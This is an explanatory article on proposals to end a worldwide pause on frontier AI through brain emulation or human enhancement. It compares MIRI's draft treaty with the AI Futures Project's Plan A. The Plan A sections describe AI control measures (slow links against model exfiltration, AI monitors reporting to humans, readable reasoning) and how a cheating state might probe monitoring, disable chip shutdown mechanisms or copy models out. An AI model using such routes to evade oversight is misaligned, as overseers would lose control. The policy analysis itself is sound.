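# Brain emulation as the endgame of a global pause on frontier AI

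## Brain emulation and a pause on frontier AI: the basics

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain would. A running emulation of a human brain would be an emulated person, and making one is popularly called "mind uploading". Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. Some people who want a worldwide halt to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) work have since proposed emulation as the way to end the halt.

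Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which companies build using machine learning. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than all humans at every kind of thinking. It doesn't exist yet, but many AI companies say they are aiming for it. A pause, in this debate, means an enforced worldwide halt to training more capable frontier AI, whether it lasts two years or fifty.

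### From a preserved brain to a running model

Brain emulation has three steps. First, technicians preserve a brain and image it finely enough to see every neuron and synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another). Second, researchers turn the image into a model of how those neurons behave and change with experience. Third, a computer runs the model, which is connected to a simulated or robotic body that gives it senses and a way to act.

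The imaging destroys the brain, so it can only be done after death. Currently, a laboratory preserves the tissue with chemicals, cuts it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographs them with an electron microscope. AI software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the tracing. The result is a connectome, a complete map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them. Even a small connectome takes a lot of work. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) puts the labour behind a map of 166,700 fruit fly neurons at the equivalent of 44 years of one person's work.

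A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how readily each neuron fires or how strongly each synapse acts, and electron microscopes pick up little of the chemistry that would reveal these properties. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts recording living brains as a core capability of the field, alongside mapping and modelling. Researchers can use some recordings to adjust the model until its activity matches the animal's, and hold back others to test the result.

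The modeller also has to choose how much detail to include. The simplest useful model of a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the sum passes a threshold. More detailed models track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. Synapses can have fixed strengths, or they can follow update rules that change them with experience, which is how a brain learns. Nobody yet knows how much of this biology a faithful emulation needs.

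A model with fixed synapses is a frozen emulation, which can react but cannot learn or form new memories. In the best-known recent demonstration, in March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a frozen model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, driving a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has no update rules and cannot form a memory. Such a model is still useful to science, but the proposal needs emulations that learn, because a frozen emulation of a person could not follow an argument for long, let alone spend years working out what to do about superintelligence.

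### Imitating a person, and modelling people in general

An AI model trained on data can also sound like a human being, but it differs from an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a system a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original by whatever means, and an emulation if it does so by carrying out the same internal chain of causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail.

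Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can convincingly reproduce the author's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary model is also likely to go wrong in situations unlike those in its training text. A decision about whether to build superintelligence would be such a situation, which is a good reason for the proposal to call for emulation rather than skilful imitation.

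Other projects model the human brain without copying any particular person's. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) aims to build a predictive model of the human brain over ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, while scanners record their brain activity from outside the skull. The team plans to collect data for five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported open questions about the project's usefulness and feasibility. Even if the project fully succeeded, its model would show how human brains tend to respond but contain no individual's memories. Supercomputer simulations that have approached the human brain in size also contain no individual's memories. They were tests of the hardware and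 used simplified neurons and no real person's connectome.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a shorter web edition of the 2025 report, sets minimum requirements for calling a model a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. Learning is not required, so a model that cannot learn could still count as an emulation. News of a first "emulated" mouse or human would therefore not be enough to show that the model could learn.

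### What a pause would restrict

AI companies make their systems more capable by using more computation for training and by finding better methods. A pause has to limit both, because if it limited only one, companies could still make progress through the other.

Training sets a model's internal numbers, of which the largest systems have hundreds of billions or more. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps in the run. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these steps a machine performs each second. Speed is usually expressed in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 990 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15, at the precision used for AI. One H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need 12 days. A rule about the size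 of training runs is therefore hard to enforce without a rule about how many chips anyone may gather in one place, and chips are easier to find than software.

Research is the hardest of the three to police. Algorithmic progress lets developers train the same AI capability with fewer operations. By one widely used estimate, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a pause, a capability that took 10^24 FLOP at the start would take about 10^23 two years later, and any fixed limit on training compute would permit more and more capable systems. For this reason, the most thorough plans for a pause also restrict research on AI algorithms.

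### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with present methods would cause human extinction. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a model treaty with commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead the agreement, other countries would join, and a technical body would carry out inspections. The draft sorts training runs by size. The last column below shows how long a run of each size would take on 16 H100-equivalents running continuously at full speed.

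| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval, then monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than 2 years |

That column uses 16 chips because the draft treaty bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the treaty, that much hardware cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Household computers fall far below the limit. Scher and colleagues chose it to make a large illegal run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow", and the arithmetic mostly supports them. Training rarely reaches more than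 about half of a chip's rated speed, so a run of 10^24 FLOP on a legal private cluster would take closer to four years than two. This estimate assumes that training methods don't improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could match the run's capability in under three months at full speed, or about five at half speed.

The ban would apply well below the 2025 frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. No company could lawfully train a new model on that scale. Runs in the middle band would be permitted, but developers would have to submit their code, data and a FLOP estimate, and inspectors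 from both the United States and China would have to approve. The technical body could then stop a run that alarmed it. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers best guesses, for negotiators to revise.

Existing AI would stay in use. Owners of large clusters would move their chips to monitored sites, where the chips could keep running existing models. The draft also allows for specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. Research toward more capable general-purpose AI would be controlled or illegal.

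Scher and colleagues expect that the halt may need to last decades. They suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to carry AI development forward. Brain emulation is not among these conditions, so people who want it as the endgame are adding a goal that the treaty could work without.

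### Where the two technologies stand in December 2026

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have improved greatly since the MIRI team published its draft. They now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. The draft's most generous provision left existing models in use. Scher and colleagues included it on the assumption that the halt would come before AI could do much of the work of AI development. If the halt came later, they wrote, governments would have to control the running of AI systems as well as their training, and by more intrusive means. A pause that began now would probably have to be stricter than the one they drafted.

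Emulation is much further from its goal. The largest connectome of any whole brain is that of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced its completion on September 3, 2026, after a decade of joint work between Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. It has about 125 million connections and includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. A complete, human-checked map of a young zebrafish's brain is on the way. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the fly's nervous system, and Januszewski and Jain describe mapping them as "not yet possible".

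No team has announced a connectome for a whole mouse brain either. Princeton University (2025) reported a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about 0.2 percent of the whole brain, containing more than half a billion connections. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. The largest human sample at similar resolution is also about one cubic millimetre, and as of the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, human checkers had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

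Recording also lags, as no one has captured the activity of every neuron at once in any animal, even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A determined government could multiply that number quickly, so current progress is weak evidence of how fast a well-funded effort would go.

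### The proposal and what it depends on

Governments would halt the training of more capable frontier AI worldwide until researchers can emulate human brains or make living people more intelligent (human enhancement). The emulated or enhanced people would then decide whether and how to build superintelligence.

The plan depends largely on whether governments could maintain a pause for as long as emulation takes to develop, even as training gets cheaper. If they couldn't, the plan would fail even if every step of the science worked. The main alternative is a shorter slowdown in which AI systems do much of the safety research, so it would not have to last until emulation is ready.

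The limits on computing could also restrict emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10^19 FLOP/s, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than 600 times what the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites. The draft also defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, which would include an emulated person. Lawmakers would need some way to permit emulation while forbidding AI. They would face the same problem with laboratory research, because discoveries about how brains learn might help someone build better AI.

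It is also unclear whether emulated people could be trusted with the decision, because somebody else would own the computers they ran on and could copy or alter them. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to agree on a halt. Under the emulation proposal, the public would also have to accept mind uploading as the reason for waiting.

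## The case for pausing AI until people can be emulated or enhanced

The best-known advocates of this plan are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Nate Soares, its president. They have made the case piecemeal, in a magazine article, interviews, two footnotes and the online supplement to a book. Most of it is about making people smarter by any means, with emulation as one option.

Proponents of this pause rely on four premises. Alignment is too hard for people of today's ability. A pause on its own would only delay the danger. An emulated or enhanced person, unlike an AI, would start with human values. People who were intelligent enough could solve alignment, or at least judge when it was safe to proceed.

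### Why present-day researchers might fail

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment has a solution, but they doubt that anyone alive could reliably recognise it. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a researcher's belief that they have solved alignment is not yet good evidence that they have. They compare such researchers to alchemists, who mistook their theories for knowledge of how to make gold. Most sciences can tolerate such mistakes, because scientists can correct a theory after a failed experiment and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a serious error with superintelligence to kill everyone, so researchers would have to be right the first time.

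Yudkowsky and Soares cite Albert Einstein as evidence that someone can reason this well. He worked out general relativity from thin evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects. Such people are rare, and the plan calls for a large number of researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein. These researchers would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think AI could replace them, because an AI able to solve the problem would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer.

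One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update disputed that unenhanced people would fail to solve alignment. The reader replied that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades searching for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the idea. On this view, slow progress so far is weak evidence of failure, and a solution could come within ten years. This is a fair point about finding a solution, but it is less relevant to recognising one. Physicists could test relativity against observation and survive being wrong, while people testing a solution to alignment might not.

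### What a pause alone would leave undone

Yudkowsky made his most widely read call for a halt in *TIME* on March 29, 2023. He declined to sign an open letter from the same day that asked AI companies to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He wrote that he would back a six-month moratorium if it came with a plan for survival, but that no such plan existed. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with a limit on computing power that would fall as training methods improved.

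AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to its 2023 abilities, and he guessed that making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, which implies 30 years or more. This is a loose analogy rather than a forecast, but it shows roughly how long a pause he had in mind.

If the same kind of researchers spent those 30 years failing at the same problem, the world would be no safer. Yudkowsky did not discuss enhancement in the article, but he said he might allow one exception to the ban, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where it talked or planned. He would drop this exception if it complicated the ban.

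In a podcast interview recorded the next day, he explained what the exception was for. He said alignment would not be solved in a few years, and he hoped human enhancement would work instead. He doubted there would be time for genetic engineering, and called enhancement a "Hail Mary pass". His other long shots included using brain scanners to train people out of rationalising. Another was to slice, scan and simulate a brain, then upgrade the upload or run it faster. He said uploads were "quite dangerous" but lacked the "utter lethality" of AI.

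In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that the shutdown has to come first. Enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies, because they would need years or decades to do their work. The pause therefore has to last long enough to produce these researchers and for them to finish that work. If doctors could begin enhancing embryos on the first day of a pause, the children would need about 25 years to become researchers, and ten years of work would bring the total to 35. Methods that worked on adults would avoid most of the 25-year wait.

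With emulation, the first period would last as long as the technology took to develop. The second might be short, since a person emulated at ten times normal speed could do ten years of thinking in one. But forecasters didn't expect emulation to arrive before human-level AI either. Around the time of MIRI's 2024 update, those on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of mind uploading coming first at 1 percent.

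### Why start from a human mind

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned", meaning that even the most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. Enhanced people would keep the same brain structure and emotions. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal for collaborators on the book's website, they add that people have some chance of telling which candidates for enhancement are actually kind, which nobody can yet do for an AI trained to sound kind.

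Yudkowsky and Soares also ask for only a modest increase in intelligence. The enhanced researchers would need just enough ability to design a superintelligence whose workings they understood, unlike the systems today's companies grow, which nobody understands. They would not have to stay sane and decent while becoming millions of times more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that such a group might try to seize power, and propose choosing visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and placing them in institutions with good incentives.

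These arguments fit a living person better than an emulated one. A faithful emulation would inherit the original person's values, but a crude one might not. The operators of any emulation could also copy it, speed it up and edit it, so the increase in ability might not stay modest.

Anna Salamon thought emulation might help people build safe AI, but she did not regard it as a stable stopping point. She discussed this in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, an early talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. One reason to doubt that emulation would be stable is that emulated researchers, if they ran fast enough, could design advanced AI sooner than biological ones.

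### What the smarter people would do

The last premise is the vaguest. When someone asked online how augmented researchers would solve alignment, Yudkowsky replied that they could do it however they liked, and that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder". This is consistent with his view that the problem is beyond people like himself. But it gives outsiders no way to tell how much enhancement would be enough, and a laboratory cannot measure "one or two steps beyond Einstein".

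The appeal on the book's website argues that enhanced researchers might be useful even if they could not solve alignment. They might design better treaties, institutions and professional rules. They might also speed up medicine and science so much that people saw less reason to hurry toward superhuman AI.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes on human intelligence amplification, makes a more general case. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he applies the reversal test, a method from Nick Bostrom's work on the ethics of enhancement. He argues that making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of extinction. It would be an odd coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it would probably reduce the risk.

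The first step is weaker than he allows, because greater intelligence might help humanity build superintelligence sooner, or build it when it otherwise never could. A pause would resolve much of this objection if it also kept the enhanced people from doing the dangerous work.

### Who names emulation, and who means enhancement

MIRI's leaders have made their clearest statements about emulation in two footnotes to the 2024 strategy update, which chief executive Malo Bourgon wrote. In one, he reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They would pursue cognitive enhancement first, "e.g., via uploading", and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. Bourgon notes that others at MIRI have different levels of hope for alignment research today.

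The other footnote gives a reason to prefer emulation that has little to do with intelligence. MIRI's leaders would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, so they want the ban to end someday, but regulators might find it very hard to tell when building it had become safe. Soares therefore suggested that researchers stop trying to build human-level AI from scratch and work on emulation or enhancement, where the risks would be far lower and success much easier to recognise. A regulator could, for instance, check whether an emulation had the original person's memories and reasoned as they did, whereas nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence is aligned.

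Since then, the public emphasis has moved toward biology. The reading list in the appeal on the book's website covers embryo selection, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces, but not emulation. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several paths to explore after a shutdown. Yudkowsky also made the general case for enhancement in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Faggella.

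| Date | Statement | What should happen during the halt | Emulation named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky in *TIME* | Decades of safety work, perhaps with an exception for biology AI | No |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky's podcast interview | Enhancement, as a long shot | Yes, as one option |
| January 2024 | MIRI's strategy update | Emulation or enhancement, then alignment | Yes |
| 2025 | Supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Enhancement, among other paths | No |
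| November 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Alignment research and controls on misuse | No |

The MIRI draft agreement ties the end of the halt to alignment research, so in practice officials from the United States and China would have to agree that the alignment researchers had succeeded. Soares expected regulators to find that judgment very difficult.

If emulation were the condition for ending the ban, it would be easier to check whether the condition had been met. But the ban could not end that day, because the emulated people would only then be starting work on alignment. The treaty would need a second exit condition, which would again depend on someone's judgment that superintelligence was safe to build.

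There is also a political reason to leave emulation out, because a treaty that required its members to endorse mind uploading would probably attract fewer of them. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who dislike the idea of enhancement to join them in shutting down frontier AI development anyway, and to argue about enhancement later.

### Should emulation come before superintelligent AI?

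In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages of developing emulation before AI. People might understand emulations better than AI built from scratch, emulations would inherit human motives, and the change might come more slowly. He also saw serious drawbacks. Unfinished emulation research could produce brain-inspired AI. The forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the same concern. Humanity would also have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to emulation and then to superintelligent AI.

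A small calculation shows what this second transition costs. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if superintelligent AI comes first. Let *e* be the chance that emulation itself leads to catastrophe, and *b* the chance that AI does so later, in a world that already has emulations. Emulation first is the safer order only if

(1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) > 1 − *a*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *e* is 10 percent. Someone who puts *a* at 90 percent should favour pursuing emulation first if that would bring the later AI risk below about 89 percent. Someone who puts *a* at 20 percent would need the later risk to fall below about 11 percent. For someone who puts *a* at 10 percent, pursuing emulation first could not help even if it made AI perfectly safe. People as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have much more reason to accept the dangers of emulation than people who think AI will probably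 go well.

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion. He thought the case for promoting emulation research was strongest for people who were very pessimistic about controlling AI but not too worried about brain-inspired AI, competition among many powerful actors, or the second transition. It was strongest if they also expected emulation and AI to arrive at around the same time by default, and wanted superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

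The condition about timing clearly fails in 2026, because AI is far ahead. An enforced pause could make up for this by holding AI back while emulation caught up. Bostrom's doubts don't apply directly to the proposal, because he was weighing whether to encourage emulation research without assuming a worldwide ban on AI research. In an article the same year, he suggested that the most attractive route to superintelligence might be to enhance human biological cognition first.

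### Other versions of the plan

In an online discussion of MIRI's update, one participant ranked a moratorium first, mind uploads second, and superintelligence made by machine learning third. On this view, emulation research and campaigning for a pause should be pursued together, and the research should begin before the pause so that trained researchers are ready if the pause is short or fragile.

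Another participant agreed with the order but saw a much wider gap between a moratorium and uploads. This participant argued that even a very kind person could destroy humanity by accident if given superintelligence and millions of years of subjective time. The pause should, in this participant's view, last until there was a global consensus to accept the remaining risk. One suggested safeguard was to upload many people with varied values and augment them all slowly, so that none gained too much power over the others.

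*Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* (2025) proposes emulating a human brain without any brain imaging. The proposal is speculative, and its writer disclaims any expertise. Researchers would simulate a human nervous system from the earliest stage of development and let it grow. They would build models of proteins from chemistry simulations, then use those to model the structures inside cells, then whole cells, and finally a brain. At each level they would check the simulation against laboratory data, then train an AI model to reproduce the simulation's behaviour with less computation.

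The proposal's reason for optimism is that the instructions for a human cell are compact. The genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. Millions of identical parts can also share the same parameters, so researchers would need less data to fit them. But a short set of instructions can still take an enormous amount of computation to carry out. The plan depends on approximations that take little computation, which nobody has yet produced for a whole neuron, let alone a developing brain.

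Such a simulation would be a new person rather than a copy of an existing one, so it would not be a brain emulation in the sense used here. It would need a simulated body and a childhood. That gives up one of the main attractions of the human route, the chance to choose adults whose character others already know. The simulated people would begin as ordinary researchers, copied many times and perhaps running fast. Later they might make one volunteer slightly smarter while the others watched for changes.

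The scanless plan would need a long but narrow pause. In reply to a critic, the proposal's author said the pause would cover only general-purpose language models above a certain level, giving OpenAI's o1 and o3 as examples. Work on successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, could continue. This resembles Yudkowsky's exception for biology AI, but his exception doesn't cover systems that can talk and plan, as the finished product would.

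Wei Dai wants to pause AI because of the difficulty of philosophy as well as the alignment problem. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and, according to Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, for long-standing contributions to AI safety and metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it has gone right. A well-aligned superintelligence could still act on a mistaken view of what is valuable. Dai argues that pausing now would give people time to work on such questions.

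In the LessWrong discussion *A world of competing human emulations*, Dai preferred to continue the pause until someone had clearly solved metaphilosophy, then build an AI assistant with exceptional philosophical skill and use it to help finish the work on alignment. Uploading carefully selected people seemed "somewhat ok" to him but "a lot scarier", partly because power corrupts. Choosing candidates for their philosophical ability would also produce an unrepresentative group, with a far higher share of atheists than the general population.

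Dai thought the pause would need to last several decades, and that people should probably enhance human intelligence before building the assistant. His version therefore also relies on smarter people, but it doesn't need emulation. His condition for ending the pause is even harder to verify than a solution to alignment, because philosophers have no agreed test for whether a philosophical problem has been solved.

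## The case for a shorter slowdown in which AI does the safety research

The main rival to the emulation plan also starts with a deal between the United States and China. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, published a long scenario titled *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that goes badly, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and the group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

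The authors expect superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing, and they want to delay it to about 2040. That delay of about ten years is roughly a third of the time Yudkowsky had in mind. They think it could be enough because AI systems, working under safeguards, would do most of the safety research.

### How Plan A would work

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, outlines its steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, a series of alarming advances convinces the US government that it has lost control of the situation, and the president proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

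Neither country trusts the other, so they begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips. They also use customer records to trace the chips already sold, and move those into data centres that the other side can inspect. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. Some of the monitoring technology still has to be developed, which Alexander thinks would take one or two years.

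From the early 2030s, companies train more capable systems under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and put those systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, if everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says this last step is quick only for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, people should let them take that long.

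The MIRI draft agreement would restrict research on AI algorithms. Kokotajlo explains in his 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that Plan A would instead require companies to publish the designs, training methods and alignment techniques used in frontier training centres, but not the trained models. A company that cannot keep a discovery to itself has less reason to pay for one, so the plan's authors expect more of the progress to come from adding chips, which inspectors can count. Publication alone probably can't bring about this shift. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since agreed that regulators would have to provide the "load-bearing part" of the slowdown in algorithms.

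The amount of computing would also grow enormously, whereas the MIRI draft would hold it down. As a safeguard, each country could destroy the other's new chips if the deal broke down, for instance with kill switches. The growth would give people a reason to support the deal. In the scenario, the US government pays every citizen a yearly dividend, rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

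### Why its authors want AI to do the research

The simplest argument is that AIs could do far more research than people. Alexander imagines them putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. Ten thousand human researchers working through a 30-year shutdown would supply 300,000 researcher-years, and even ten billion is more than 30,000 times that. The comparison overstates the AIs' advantage, because some steps must be done in sequence and a billion copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. But even if most of the AIs' work were wasted, the rest could still far exceed what the human researchers would produce.

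Plan A's supporters also want better experiments. In a shutdown, researchers could study only existing models or small new ones. If AI kept advancing, they could test their methods on systems much closer to the kind they were worried about. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 follow-up from the AI Futures Project, similarly argues that in a slowdown within one country, advancing when there is a strong case that it is safe leaves more time to use capable AIs for safety research.

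The plan needs useful work from AIs that may not be trustworthy, so it relies on "control", which means arranging things so that an AI cannot do serious harm even if it wants to. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for USB drives. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the researchers' AIs do and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Developers keep the models' written reasoning readable, and other teams constantly attack the security to find its holes. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the capability ceiling is set below that level.

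These AIs would first have to make themselves, or their immediate successors, trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. The enormous research effort would begin only after that. In the best case, it would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI whose good behaviour people could prove.

The case for a shorter slowdown depends a lot on the order in which AI acquires its skills. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses the minimum level at which AIs could take over technical safety work, and finds the reason for stopping there "pretty fuzzy". If safety requires conceptual research that is hard to check, and AIs are comparatively bad at it, they might already be accelerating AI development tremendously by the time they are good enough to do it. The ceiling on AI capabilities would then have to be set at a much more dangerous level than the scenario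 suggests.

Soares disputes this point in remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz collected for *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people working with AIs on alignment to "converge on wrong answers". He thinks the right answer is probably to give up on anything like modern methods, and that people would push ahead instead of accepting it. More researcher-years would not make a correct solution easier to recognise.

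The AI Futures Project has a partial answer. A reader of its launch post doubted that humans would still be in charge after ten years alongside millions of human-level AIs. An author replied that if control failed below the level of top experts, governments should pause at whatever lower level it did work. If alignment took longer than expected, the scenario would take more years. The team is less confident about philosophy. Another reader asked how the scenario's AIs had become good enough at it to settle what a good future would be, and an author agreed that this might be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more.

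### Plan S, the full shutdown

The scenario also describes four alternatives. In Plan B the United States sabotages its rivals' projects to gain time, in Plan C it uses its lead to work on safety, and in Plan D it races. Plan S, to shut everything down, is the closest to what MIRI wants, and the authors are sympathetic to it. One of them told a reader that it was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

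The authors rank the pause lower mainly because they expect the deal to break down. If governments had spent the time forbidding AI progress, the race would then resume roughly where it had stopped. Given a fixed number of years, the authors would rather have capable AIs helping with safety research.

One author estimates, with wide uncertainty, a roughly 35 to 40 percent chance that a slowdown or pause deal collapses or loses much of its force within five years. If the same rate applied to every later five-year period, a deal would have a 36 to 42 percent chance of staying effective for ten years and a 5 to 8 percent chance for thirty. Plan A's deal would then probably stop being effective before 2040. But for a thirty-year shutdown to be the better choice, it would have to be about six to eight times as likely as Plan A to produce a correct solution if the deal lasted. If the risk were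 only 5 percent in each five-year period, the shutdown would need to be just 1.2 times as likely.

That calculation assumes a breakdown would be equally bad under both plans, which is doubtful. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the computing built up under Plan A would make a breakdown more dangerous. A country preparing to cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. It might secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips, or copy its best models elsewhere just before the other side destroyed its data centres. A few days' delay in responding could be fatal. After a failed Plan S, a country that cheated would have much less computing power to use, at least at first.

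The politics are also less one-sided than the ranking suggests. The authors think it would be hard to win support for a shutdown, but a supporter of the slowdown conceded in another discussion that a shutdown might appeal more to people who dislike technology, since Plan A involves automating much of the economy. In September 2026 a reader of *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argued that Plan S was simpler, had fewer ways to fail, and was already gaining political momentum. The reply was that a deal against all AI progress could not last forever, and that the world would then have to choose among the other plans.

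Plan S as written does not include human enhancement. When a reader asked why, an author said that he had described the alternatives in less detail, that the subject would put many readers off, and that he thought it less important than others did. He added that better public reasoning or reliable lie detectors might prepare the world just as well, and that enhanced people might race to superintelligence faster. The reader replied that enhancement was what the extra time was for, and suggested emulating some smart and wise people at high speed and trusting them to prevent superintelligence.

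The reader and the author were partly talking about different things. The reader meant raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations, or about 45 points, which the author thought almost impossible within 30 years. The emulation plan needs only a small group, so that objection doesn't apply to it.

### Limiting chips instead of research

Several readers liked the idea of a slowdown but doubted that governments could manage research. One imagined an American regulator with 200 staff, 50 of whom had joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre harming fish. The regulator would try to work out whether a vague paper from India had made everyone's models more dangerous, but other companies would copy the method before it reached a view. He guessed that such regulation could slow progress by at most a factor of two.

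A variant called Plan A* would let research continue but restrict the supply of computing power. Its proposer thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gave no calculation. Another participant in the launch discussion counted Plan A* among about five plans competitive with the published one.

The reader with the fish story wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines that print their circuits, then disperse the engineers. If the deal later failed, he expected rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive the deal. China's experience gives his estimate some support. It has been trying to build the most advanced type of lithography machine since about 2019. According to press reports cited in the thread, its team includes former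 employees of the leading manufacturer, yet it aims to make working chips with the machine by 2028.

One Plan A author called this "plausibly as good or better", but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if the world had given up its other chips. The reader answered that AI chips mostly wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. Destroying the industry could also delay emulation, which would need the same chips.

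### Does a shutdown need an exit plan?

The two camps had already argued about how a pause should end in the discussion that followed the MIRI draft agreement in November 2025. A supporter of the slowdown complained that the draft had no good exit plan. He meant that it would greatly slow the practical safety research that might make lifting the ban possible, because researchers would lose access to capable models and large amounts of computing.

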